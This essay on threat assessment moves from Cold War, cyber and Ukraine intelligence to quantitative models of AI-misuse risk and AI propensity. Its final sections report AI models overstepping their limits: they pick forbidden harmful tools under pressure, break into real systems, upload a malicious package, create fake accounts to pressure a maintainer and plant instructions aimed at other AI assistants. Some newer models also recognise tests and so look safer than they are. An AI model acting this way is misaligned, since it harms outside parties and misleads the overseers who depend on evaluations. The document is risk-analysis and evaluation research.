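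Stigler doubts that the missiles were worth such a risk. The Soviet Union had 3,322 warheads at the time and about 45,000 in 1986, and the United States tolerated the larger arsenal. The later peace is weaker evidence than Stigler suggests, since dangerous situations often end well by luck and the crisis may have made both sides more careful. Kennedy may also have overestimated the chance of war, but if he believed his estimate, he needed a very strong reason to accept the risk.

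Arming against a rival can also provoke it, a problem known as the security dilemma. Suppose new defences cut the chance that a neighbour's attack would succeed from 0.5 to 0.25, but frighten the neighbour enough to raise its chance of attacking from 0.02 to 0.05. The probability of a successful attack then rises from 0.01 to 0.0125. An analyst who has fixed intent at 1 sees only the fall from 0.5 to 0.25, because intent cannot rise above 1. Stigler cites the early 1980s, when President Reagan's speeches and a military exercise called Able Archer made Soviet leaders genuinely fear an American attack.

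Striking first can look prudent to anyone who thinks an attack is certain. Early in the Cold War, the American general Orvil Anderson said that, if ordered, he could break up the Soviet Union's five atomic bomb sites in a week. Kennedy later considered strikes to stop China from getting the bomb. Neither attack took place, and neither country has since used a nuclear weapon in war, so attacking would have been a mistake that the United States could not have undone.

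Intent can also become less hostile quickly. In 2006, on the day before a ceasefire with Israel, the Lebanese group Hizballah fired 246 rockets, more than on any other day of the war. It stopped when Israel did, and largely held back for the ten years up to Stigler's article. Its capability was much the same before and after the ceasefire, so a score based on capability alone would not have reflected the change in intent.

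### Why cyber analysts assume the worst

Some analysts assume the worst because they have little information. In the 2012 article *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace*, Lin argues that this is especially common with cyber attacks. Policymakers tend to regard very uncertain assessments as useless, which gives analysts a reason to play down their uncertainty. Analysts without hard information also have few arguments against a colleague who expects the worst.

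Even the identity of a cyber attacker is often unclear. If an attack comes from computers in one country, the government there may have ordered it, or junior officials may have acted without permission. It could also be the work of patriotic citizens, criminals, or foreigners who have taken over the computers. People often add to the alarm by calling digital spying a "cyber-attack", although states regularly spy on one another without going to war.

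Capability is just as hard to assess. An analyst can be confident that an enemy tank will not cross rough ground at 100 miles an hour, but malicious software has no such obvious limits. In January 2003, the Sapphire worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. A flaw in its random number generator slowed its spread, and nobody could have known about the flaw without inspecting the code. Counting cyber weapons does not help much, since an attacker can copy them at no cost.

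Lin thinks analysts therefore tend to imagine an attacker who has every possible weapon and makes no mistakes, facing a defender who performs only as well as usual. Even when the two sides are equal, this comparison always favours the attacker. If an analyst sets intent to 1, the threat score equals the capability score, which here is also a worst-case guess.

Lin accepts that some adversaries may be as hostile as the worst assessments suggest, and does not conclude that the danger is small. Policymakers who believe some adversaries are that hostile should expect some attacks to succeed, so they should spend more of their money on recovering quickly and on working without the damaged systems.

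### Whether capability is easier to know

The case for assuming maximum intent depends partly on analysts being able to measure capability but not intent. Grabo, a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, thought analysts should assess capability first but doubted that it was always easier to assess than intent. Before the Chinese offensive in Korea, China had probably sent at least twice as many troops to Manchuria as most estimates indicated. In Vietnam, captured documents and prisoners sometimes revealed the communists' plans for a whole season, while American analysts struggled to estimate how many supplies were reaching communist units.

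American intelligence agencies correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. But they also told the White House that Russia would win within days, according to The Intercept (2022), and the CIA was already planning to support Ukrainian guerrillas after a Russian victory. Instead, Ukraine's army held Kyiv.

Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien conclude in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a 2024 review for the research organisation CSIS, that experts "grossly overestimated Russian military capabilities" and dismissed Ukraine's chances of resisting. In the foreword, which the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) reprinted with other excerpts, the historian Hew Strachan attributes part of the error to counting troops and equipment. On paper, Russia had 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, but at the end of 2021 it had only about 175,000 on the Ukrainian border, fewer than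 Ukraine's whole active force.

Analysts also misjudged the Ukrainians' willingness to fight. Merchant and Lee (2022) report in *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* that Scott Berrier, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted he had doubted it. The agencies then began to review how they assess both "will to fight" and "capacity to fight". An army's strength depends partly on what its soldiers want, so analysts cannot always measure capability without considering motives.

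Overestimating Russia may have hurt Ukraine, although people sometimes defend overestimating an enemy as the safer mistake. Cohen and O'Brien say that pessimism about Ukraine limited military aid before the invasion, because some experts argued that Russia would win before the aid could make a difference. Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, notes that this effect is hard to verify in hindsight.

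Renz also disputes that specialists on the Russian military were mainly to blame. Many had warned for years against exaggerating Russia's strength, but politicians and commentators preferred a more frightening picture after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Renz doubts that better analysis would reliably prevent such errors, because an army's performance depends on its opponent, its strategy and chance. Russian forces took Crimea almost without resistance, then failed at Kyiv eight years later. If Renz is right, capability is even harder to judge than Cohen and O'Brien suggest, since they expect analysts to do better next time.

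The same history includes failures to judge intent. Bick and Potter point out that American officials did not foresee the seizure of Crimea or Russia's direct intervention in Syria in 2015. In 2021 the intelligence agencies concluded that Putin was preparing a large invasion only after they obtained specific information about Russian plans, which analysts cannot count on having. Bick and Potter suggest giving more weight to what leaders repeatedly say about their long-term aims, but distrusting what they say about timing.

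### A limit is not an estimate

Setting intent to 1 gives the highest value the threat could have, as long as the analyst has not underestimated capability. This upper limit can settle some questions. If a group could do at most $50,000 of damage a year, nobody should spend $1 million a year on stopping it, however hostile it is. Some AI companies similarly set capability thresholds that call for extra safeguards once a system could do serious harm. When the limit is high, though, the analyst still needs to look at intent.

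Lin reports that many analysts feel obliged to present the worst case so that policymakers know how bad things could get. This is useful if the reader knows what the number means. But as a report passes from analysts to editors to ministers, "at most 0.9, if it is certain to attack" can easily become "0.9", which is a very different claim.

Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction warned that worst-case estimates, "shorn of their caveats", could become the "prevailing wisdom", according to a press report on the Global Policy Forum site. The review described analysts as overreacting to earlier errors.

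Upper limits also mislead when officials combine them. If officials assign each of ten countries an intent of 1 for the coming year, their figures imply ten attacks, which no analyst expects.

### Using a range of intent

A cautious government can apply Brown and Cox's robust optimisation to the plausible range of intent instead of setting intent to 1. It would then choose the defence whose largest expected loss across that range is smallest.

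Suppose a government can afford to prepare for an attack by only one of two neighbours. The strong neighbour is friendly, but its attack would cost $1,000 billion. The weak neighbour is hostile, and its attack would cost $200 billion. Preparing for either attack would halve its cost. Officials think the strong neighbour's chance of attacking is between 0 and 0.01, and the weak neighbour's is between 0.05 and 0.3. The table gives the total expected loss, in billions of dollars.

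| Intent of strong and weak neighbour | Prepare for the strong one | Prepare for the weak one |
|---|---|---|
| Both set to 1 | 700 | 1,100 |
| Highest plausible: 0.01 and 0.3 | 65 | 40 |
| Lowest plausible: 0 and 0.05 | 10 | 5 |

If the government sets both intents to 1, it will prepare for its strong friend. Preparing for its weak enemy instead would minimise the largest plausible loss, and is at least as good a choice for any intents within the two ranges.

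Expected loss always rises with intent here, so it is largest when both neighbours' intent is at the top of its range. The two methods therefore give the same answer if intent could plausibly be as high as 1, and they can also agree when the top of the range is much lower. For example, a government buying ships that will last thirty years has to allow for a hostile regime taking power in the strong neighbour. Suppose this raises the top of that neighbour's range to 0.1 and leaves the other range unchanged. The largest expected loss is then $110 billion if the government prepares for the strong neighbour and $130 billion if it prepares for the weak one, so it should now prepare for the strong one.

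The method is still cautious, because it doesn't account for how likely the top of each range is. It also depends on someone choosing that top figure honestly. But the officials may not need exact figures. Preparing for the strong neighbour would save $500 billion if it attacked, and preparing for the weak one would save $100 billion if that one did. The officials therefore only have to decide whether the strong neighbour is more than a fifth as likely to attack as the weak one.

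## Estimating the risk that people misuse AI

When someone uses an AI system to commit a crime, the intent is the person's, but part of the capability comes from the system. An AI company can test what its system can do before releasing it, but it knows much less about who will use the system and what they want. People who estimate the risk of misuse therefore usually multiply a chain of terms, some about the system and some about its users:

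expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × harm per success

The first two terms depend heavily on intent, and the third is closer to capability. AI can change all four. The table draws on a discussion about ransomware among cybersecurity experts, whom the research organisation SaferAI consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

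| Term | How AI could raise it | What could limit the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | People with few technical skills could start | Established gangs may demand a deposit, and victims respond to a known name |
| Attempts per attacker | Finding weaknesses and writing attack code take less time | More attacks attract more attention |
| P(success) | Help with breaking in and moving through a network | The victim's defences, such as backups |
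| Harm per success | Attackers find more valuable data to threaten victims with | What the victim can afford to pay |

Small increases add up quickly in a product. If AI raised each term by 20 per cent, expected harm would roughly double.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from using an AI system. The amount depends on what the person could do without AI. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock gives little uplift to someone who could have watched a video, so researchers usually compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. If AI raises the chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent, expected harm triples, even though the gain is only two percentage points.

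*LLM* in these studies' titles stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measures uplift on biology problems that people can work on at a computer. All the participants were novices in biology. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding tasks, typically one each. The problems came from eight benchmarks, including a test of practical virology.

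Someone who can answer questions about viruses may still be unable to grow one. Benchmark scores don't show whether novices can get expert-level help from a model or apply it during a long, complicated task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this in a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. The few earlier hands-on studies were short, had ten or fewer participants, or both.

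Small studies easily miss uplift, so a small study that finds no significant uplift is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose 10 per cent of novices would complete a task without AI and 20 per cent would complete it with AI. With five people in each group, there is a one in three chance that nobody with AI succeeds. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

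Volunteers also differ from attackers, who may work for years and have accomplices. SaferAI points out that nobody can run a realistic trial with elite state hackers, and that a trial can measure only the systems that exist at the time.

Researchers can test far more cases by grading an AI's answers than by running studies with human participants. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute ran more than 20,000 tests of how much 14 models would help with fraud. It rated 88.5 per cent of the responses low on actionability, because most were refusals or gave only general information. A typical response would therefore give a fraudster little practical help, but a fraudster can ask repeatedly and keep the best answer. If every response had an independent 11.5 per cent chance of being more actionable, ten tries would produce at least one such answer about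 70 per cent of the time. The real figure depends on how much the more actionable answers cluster in particular models and questions.

The risk also depends on which step of an attack AI helps with. Suppose an attack requires three steps, with success rates of 90, 90 and 5 per cent. Raising one of the easy steps to 100 per cent increases the overall chance of success by a ninth, while raising the hard step to 10 per cent doubles it. Aguirre, van Soest and Sperisen therefore recommend measuring uplift on bottleneck tasks in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

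Some attacks have no such bottleneck. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the research organisation GovAI, examines an attack that would do $100 billion of damage by cutting off power to around 100 million people for about a week. GovAI found no single narrow technical skill that limits attackers, so a high score on one hacking test would be weak evidence of this risk.

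### Computer worms

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer. WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that states released in 2017, destroyed or locked data around the world. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. They identify one main bottleneck, the "elite exploit", code that uses a flaw in very common software to take control of a computer without its user doing anything. Both worms used leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed.

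Their model divides attackers into five classes by skill, and for each class it multiplies

capability × willingness × damage

Capability is the probability that the class could launch a data-damaging worm within a year if it wanted to. Willingness is the probability that at least one member of the class would launch one if able. AI that makes worms easier to write should raise capability without changing willingness, because willingness is already conditional on being able to launch one.

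Halstead and Righetti estimated willingness themselves and surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The table gives the medians.

| Class of attacker | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of about 10 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
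| State teams of about 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State teams of about 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Willingness is lowest among state teams, partly because a worm can spread back to the country that released it and cause a diplomatic crisis. The figures for hobbyists are high because there may be a million of them, and the model requires only one who wants to wreck computers. Halstead and Righetti say in retrospect that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

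This pattern affects whose uplift matters. Suppose the five classes have capabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 without AI. With the authors' figures for willingness, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.004)(1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.03) ≈ 0.05

If AI raises the capability of individual professionals from 0 to 0.1, the chance of an attack rises to 13 per cent. If it instead raises the capability of the 100-person state teams from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance rises by less than half a percentage point. The covariance between capability and willingness is strongly negative in this example, so multiplying their averages gives 0.12, about 12 times the average of their products.

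Survey respondents considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of individual professionals to write elite exploits with three months of full-time work, and anyone could download the AI without safeguards. In the model, this would raise expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When respondents estimated the risk directly, their median probability of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median for total expected damage rose two- to fivefold.

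The two methods roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and at most eight were cybersecurity experts. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. They answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model that is much better at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

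### SaferAI's ransomware estimate, step by step

In late 2025, SaferAI built nine models of cyber attacks, ranging from invoice redirection by amateurs to espionage by states. The most detailed covers criminal groups of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through a known software flaw, steal data, lock the company's files and demand a ransom.

SaferAI first estimated the harm without useful AI:

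10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The probability of 0.064 is itself a product of probabilities. SaferAI broke the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and estimated the chance of success at each step, given success at the one before. Nine of the steps can fail. Each has at least a 50 per cent chance of success, but the chance of completing the whole attack is only 6.4 per cent.

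The figures come from case studies, police and government agencies, and reports by security companies. One expert reviewed them, but they are often shaky. The estimated harm per attack is $650,000 in recovery costs plus $165,000 in ransom. The ransom figure assumes that 30 per cent of victims pay an average of $550,000. SaferAI got that average by multiplying a survey's figure of $106,000 by the ratio of mean to median ransom demands in an earlier survey. Another survey suggests that at least 56 per cent of victims pay, which would nearly double the ransom figure.

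SaferAI checked whether the total was believable. The total implies that each gang member receives about $210,000 a year in ransom before costs, which SaferAI found plausible for criminals in Russia. This check would catch a hundredfold error, but probably not a twofold one.

SaferAI next linked the terms of the chain to AI's scores on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. It asked experts how each term would change if an AI could solve a particular task and all easier ones. The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. After discussing their answers, they estimated everything again.

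Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached agreed to take part, but they covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower.

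A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. Each draw took all its values from one expert, so a draw from an expert who was pessimistic about several terms used pessimistic values for all of them. For the ransomware scenario, the imaginary experts' estimates gave a 90 per cent range from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year with the best AI of the time. The most likely value was $103 million, almost the same as the estimate without AI. Comparing these two values is misleading because the most likely value of such a lopsided distribution is far below its mean. The human experts estimated a much larger increase in expected harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

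Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two. SaferAI attributes the falls partly to the imaginary experts, who thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off the top of a range lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same, so part of the apparent drop in harm came from the method. No single term drove the increases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one.

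The model doesn't work for attacks that nobody makes yet. If amateurs never attack uranium plants, the first two terms are zero in the baseline, and multiplying zero by any amount of uplift still gives zero. Someone then has to guess how many amateurs would try, with no past attempts to base the guess on.

### Safeguards as another factor

SaferAI assumed that attackers can use all of the AI's abilities. In practice, companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and attackers try to get around the refusals, which is called jailbreaking. SaferAI suggests adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but left it out because reports in 2025 indicated that determined attackers could still use most of the best models' abilities.

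The new factor should multiply only the harm that AI adds, because an attacker who can't use the AI can still attack without it:

risk = baseline + P(access) × (risk with AI − baseline)

Suppose ransomware would do $102 million of damage a year without AI and $300 million with it, and safeguards let one attacker in five through. The risk is then about $142 million a year, which is the $102 million plus a fifth of the $198 million that AI adds. Multiplying the whole $300 million by 0.2 would give $60 million, but that wrongly assumes the safeguards also prevent damage criminals can do without AI.

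Using a single probability of access also means assuming that safeguards work equally well against everyone. Halstead and Righetti's respondents thought that safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and that sophisticated ones could probably get round them. Suppose safeguards stop 95 per cent of amateurs but only 20 per cent of professionals, and that AI would add $60 million of harm a year without them. The safeguards would prevent about five sixths of that harm if amateurs would cause $50 million of it and professionals the rest, but only about a third if those amounts were reversed. A company that tests its safeguards on ordinary users will get a result close to the first case.

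For worms, this dependence may help defenders, since the people whom safeguards stop most easily are also the most willing to attack. But safeguards help little once someone releases a similar model with weights (the numbers that make it work) that anyone can download and modify. Respondents also considered giving defenders four months with a model before such a release. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months was enough.

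### Whether easier attacks attract more attackers

Few people both want to do great harm and know how. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI will make this combination more common. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes him as writing that a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", but the article also says that such warnings rest on limited evidence.

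Halstead and Righetti use a list of 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023. Thirteen took place before 2005, and individuals were probably behind many of them. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million computers in 2000, took one person an estimated two weeks to make. From 2003 Microsoft filtered email better and fixed flaws more regularly, and attacks by individuals disappeared from the list. It seems unlikely that individuals lost the intent to attack at the same time.

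If there are still people willing to carry out the attacks, AI could bring the attacks back by giving those people the ability, without making anyone more hostile. In Halstead and Righetti's model, the resulting increase in attackers belongs under capability, not willingness.

Making attacks easier could also strengthen or weaken people's intent to carry them out. About one in eight of the listed worms seems to have been a way to show off hacking skill, and a worm that an AI wrote might not impress anyone. Criminals may also hold back because success attracts the police. The group behind Conficker, a worm that infected about ten million computers, never used it for a major attack because it had drawn too much attention.

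GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows how much the risk of an attack can depend on a few willing people. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, which GovAI equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A laboratory trial could test the assumption about graduates' abilities, but it could not measure how many of them would want to use those abilities to kill.

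AI companies' reports on misuse are the most direct evidence of who is trying to misuse AI. SaferAI cites Anthropic's reports from 2025 as examples of AI giving hackers meaningful help, and Halstead and Righetti repeated their survey partly so that respondents could consider one of them. These reports show that some attackers use AI, but they don't reliably show how many. If a company bans 100 accounts one year and 200 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become twice as good at finding it. The company also can't see what people do with models they run on their own computers, and it rarely knows whether a banned user would have attacked anyway. Aguirre and colleagues want AI companies and security teams to share a database that links AI misuse to malicious activity online, which would help with the last question.

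### Whether the numbers are worth having

Critics object that these models present guesses as measurements. The ransomware model uses scores on hacking puzzles to help predict whether a victim will pay, even though the puzzles involve no negotiation. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about SaferAI's work, one reader guessed that giving experts a detailed description of the AI and asking them directly would work better than using benchmark scores. The respondent conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation. The models also leave out much of what defenders will do with AI, and a test score from 2025 is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

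Halstead and Righetti accept that people may put too much weight on a number, and ask readers to treat theirs as rough orders of magnitude. They argue that a qualitative judgement can be just as biased, while a number at least exposes disagreement. For example, they put the willingness of teams of ten hackers at 4 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 90 per cent, but both might have agreed that "some criminal groups could be willing".

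SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact figures and recommends using them for comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first. But comparisons between its scenarios rely mostly on one AI model standing in for experts, and that model's errors may be larger for some kinds of attack than for others. The worm estimate is easier to use because it can inform some decisions despite its wide range. If safeguards would prevent half of an extra $1 billion to $10 billion of damage a year, they are worth $100 million a year anywhere in that range. If they cost $2 billion a year, they are worth buying only if the extra damage is above $4 billion, and the range is too wide to show whether it is.

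## Estimating risk from an AI system's own capability and propensity

An AI system can also do harm that nobody using it wanted. To estimate this risk, researchers still use capability, meaning what the system can do when someone pushes it to do its best. They replace intent with propensity, meaning how often the system acts in a given way when it can and the situation allows it.

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) borrow from human risk assessment the idea of judging intent as well as capability, and describe it as a move from "can-do" to "would-do". But they assume that the system is "not inherently malicious" and does harm when that looks like the easiest way to finish its task.

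A propensity is how often something behaves in a certain way under stated conditions, and it implies no purpose. A driver who speeds on one trip in ten has a propensity to speed, whether the cause is impatience or a faulty speedometer. Likewise, a model might delete files without permission in 2 per cent of the runs in which a backup fails. People who disagree about whether AI systems have intentions can still agree on that rate.

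Propensity is also easier to study than a government's intent. No analyst could rerun 1950 to see how often Soviet leaders would have chosen war, but researchers can start the same model from the same point thousands of times. The result is a conditional probability, so it can go into a product:

expected harm = runs × P(opportunity) × P(harmful act given opportunity) × P(success given act) × harm per success

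Propensity is the third term. Capability mainly affects the fourth term, but it also affects the second, because a model that cannot write malicious code has no opportunity to use it. The product is valid only if researchers measure propensity in situations like those counted in the second term.

### Measuring what a model can do and would do

To measure capability, evaluators look for a model's best performance, so they give it tools and several attempts, and often switch off its safeguards. A model that solves a problem in 5 per cent of independent attempts has a 64 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20, so an evaluator can reasonably call it capable. Someone measuring propensity would look at the 5 per cent rate itself and at what the model was told beforehand.

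PropensityBench gives a model a job and two simulated tools that could finish it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions warn against the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. Because the tools are simulated, the model can choose the harmful one without any real ability to make a pathogen or break into a computer.

Every correct call to the safe tool fails and returns an error message attributing the fault to the underlying software. The model can keep trying, give up for the moment or use the harmful tool. If it does not use the harmful tool, it receives up to 12 messages from increasingly senior people, who apply increasing pressure. The six kinds of pressure are deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to replace the model, offers of more power, and hints that nobody is checking. Combining them with 979 scenarios gives 5,874 tasks.

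The score is the share of tasks in which the model uses the harmful tool at any point, averaged over four areas. These are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which covers behaviour such as the model copying itself or acquiring resources without permission. The table gives the scores for five of the 12 models. In the last column, the harmful tool has a harmless-sounding name, but the warnings about it are the same.

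| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

How safe the models look relative to each other depends on the test conditions. GPT-4o looks safer than o3-mini without pressure but more dangerous under pressure. o4-mini looks safer than o3-mini until the tool's name changes, and then it looks more dangerous. A single propensity score for each model would hide both reversals.

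Asking the models would not have revealed the problem. When Sehwag and colleagues asked whether the harmful tool was allowed, the models answered no in more than 99 per cent of cases.

These scores are cumulative, so a model with a 5 per cent chance of giving in at each of the 13 stages, from no pressure to full pressure, would score 49 per cent. They also don't measure the chance that a model does harm on an ordinary day, when safe tools usually work. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are more useful as evidence about how to measure propensity than about the systems people use now.

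### Harm without evident malice

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

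In the worst run described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

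Anthropic had found similar cases in its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, examines four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
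- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four, and no attempt to evade oversight. It blames recklessness and biased reasoning. It defines recklessness as continuing to pursue a task even when this could lead to harm. In biased reasoning, a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

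An analyst who scored these models for malice would have put them near zero, and multiplying capability by that score would have put the threat near zero too. Yet the models planned the attacks over many hours, so the attacks were not accidents like a missile launched by an electrical fault. The fake accounts were also plainly deceptive. Propensity covers such cases without requiring anyone to decide what the model intended.

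The most obvious excuse for Mythos 5 is that it believed its victims were part of the simulation, as it often stated. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by returning the model to a point just before the attack and adding evidence that the victims were real to its summary of its work so far. Everything the model did after that point was simulated. With about four pieces of added evidence, the model would usually say, if asked, that attacking would harm a real person, but even with 16 it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 31 per cent.

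The model's reasons were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm real people.

Anthropic first reported that its models seemed to attack because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on their statements. Analysts of foreign governments face a similar problem with leaders' statements, but unlike AI researchers, they cannot edit the evidence a leader has seen and watch what happens.

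### One harmful act in ten million runs

Suppose a model does something harmful once in every ten million runs. Someone who used it 100 times a day would wait about 270 years, on average, to see it happen. If people run the model a billion times a day, the harmful act happens about 100 times a day.

Tests small enough to be practical can miss a rate of one harmful act in ten million runs. By the rule of three, researchers would need 30 million runs without a harmful act to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below that. A model that passed all 5,874 tests in PropensityBench could still commit a harmful act in about one run in 2,000. At a billion runs a day, that rate would mean half a million harmful acts.

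Researchers need far fewer test runs if they test only situations where the model has a chance to do this kind of harm. Suppose one run in 10,000 gives it a chance, and it takes one in 1,000 of those chances. The overall rate is still one in ten million, but researchers who test only those situations need about 3,000 clean runs instead of 30 million. However, they have to know which situations to test. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's limits.

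The recent incidents show how much a rate depends on which runs are in the denominator. Anthropic first found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs that could have reached the internet. They involved six runs, because one incident was a set of four runs against the same target. A later search of about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, found the same three incidents and the fourth, which Anthropic had found in the meantime.

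| Runs counted | Runs in the incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The rows cover different models and slightly different kinds of conduct. None is a rate for ordinary use, because most users do not ask a model to hack anything and released models have safeguards that these runs lacked. It would therefore be wrong to predict more than 40,000 break-ins a day by multiplying the middle rate by a billion daily runs. To use any of these rates, an analyst has to estimate how often people put a model in a comparable position.

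Harmful acts that average 100 a day may be spread unevenly across days. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a situation that causes one copy to act harmfully will probably affect others too. A faulty software update could put thousands of copies in that situation on one morning, after months without problems. The average also doesn't measure severity, and one attack on a hospital matters more than 100 deleted drafts.

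### Abler models behave differently

The same training shapes a model's capability and its propensity, so there is little reason to expect them to be independent, but the direction of the relationship is unclear. Sehwag and colleagues compared propensity with a popular measure of general ability across the 12 models and found a correlation of only about 0.10. They call the two "largely decoupled", but 12 models are too few to show that, since a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6 would fit the data. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the more capable models were slightly safer or slightly less safe.

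Newer evidence suggests that propensity has risen across one developer's models and fallen across another's. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model committed a severely harmful act about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

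When a newer model does less harm in tests, part of the apparent improvement may come from its recognising more of them. Suppose a model does harm in 10 per cent of real situations. It recognises 20 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, but behaves in the rest as it does in real situations, so its measured rate of harm is 8 per cent. If its successor does harm in 20 per cent of real situations but recognises 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to 1 per cent even though the real rate has doubled.

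Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that something like this affected their results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in their replay of the incident, but its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. They left GPT-6 Astra out of that analysis because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

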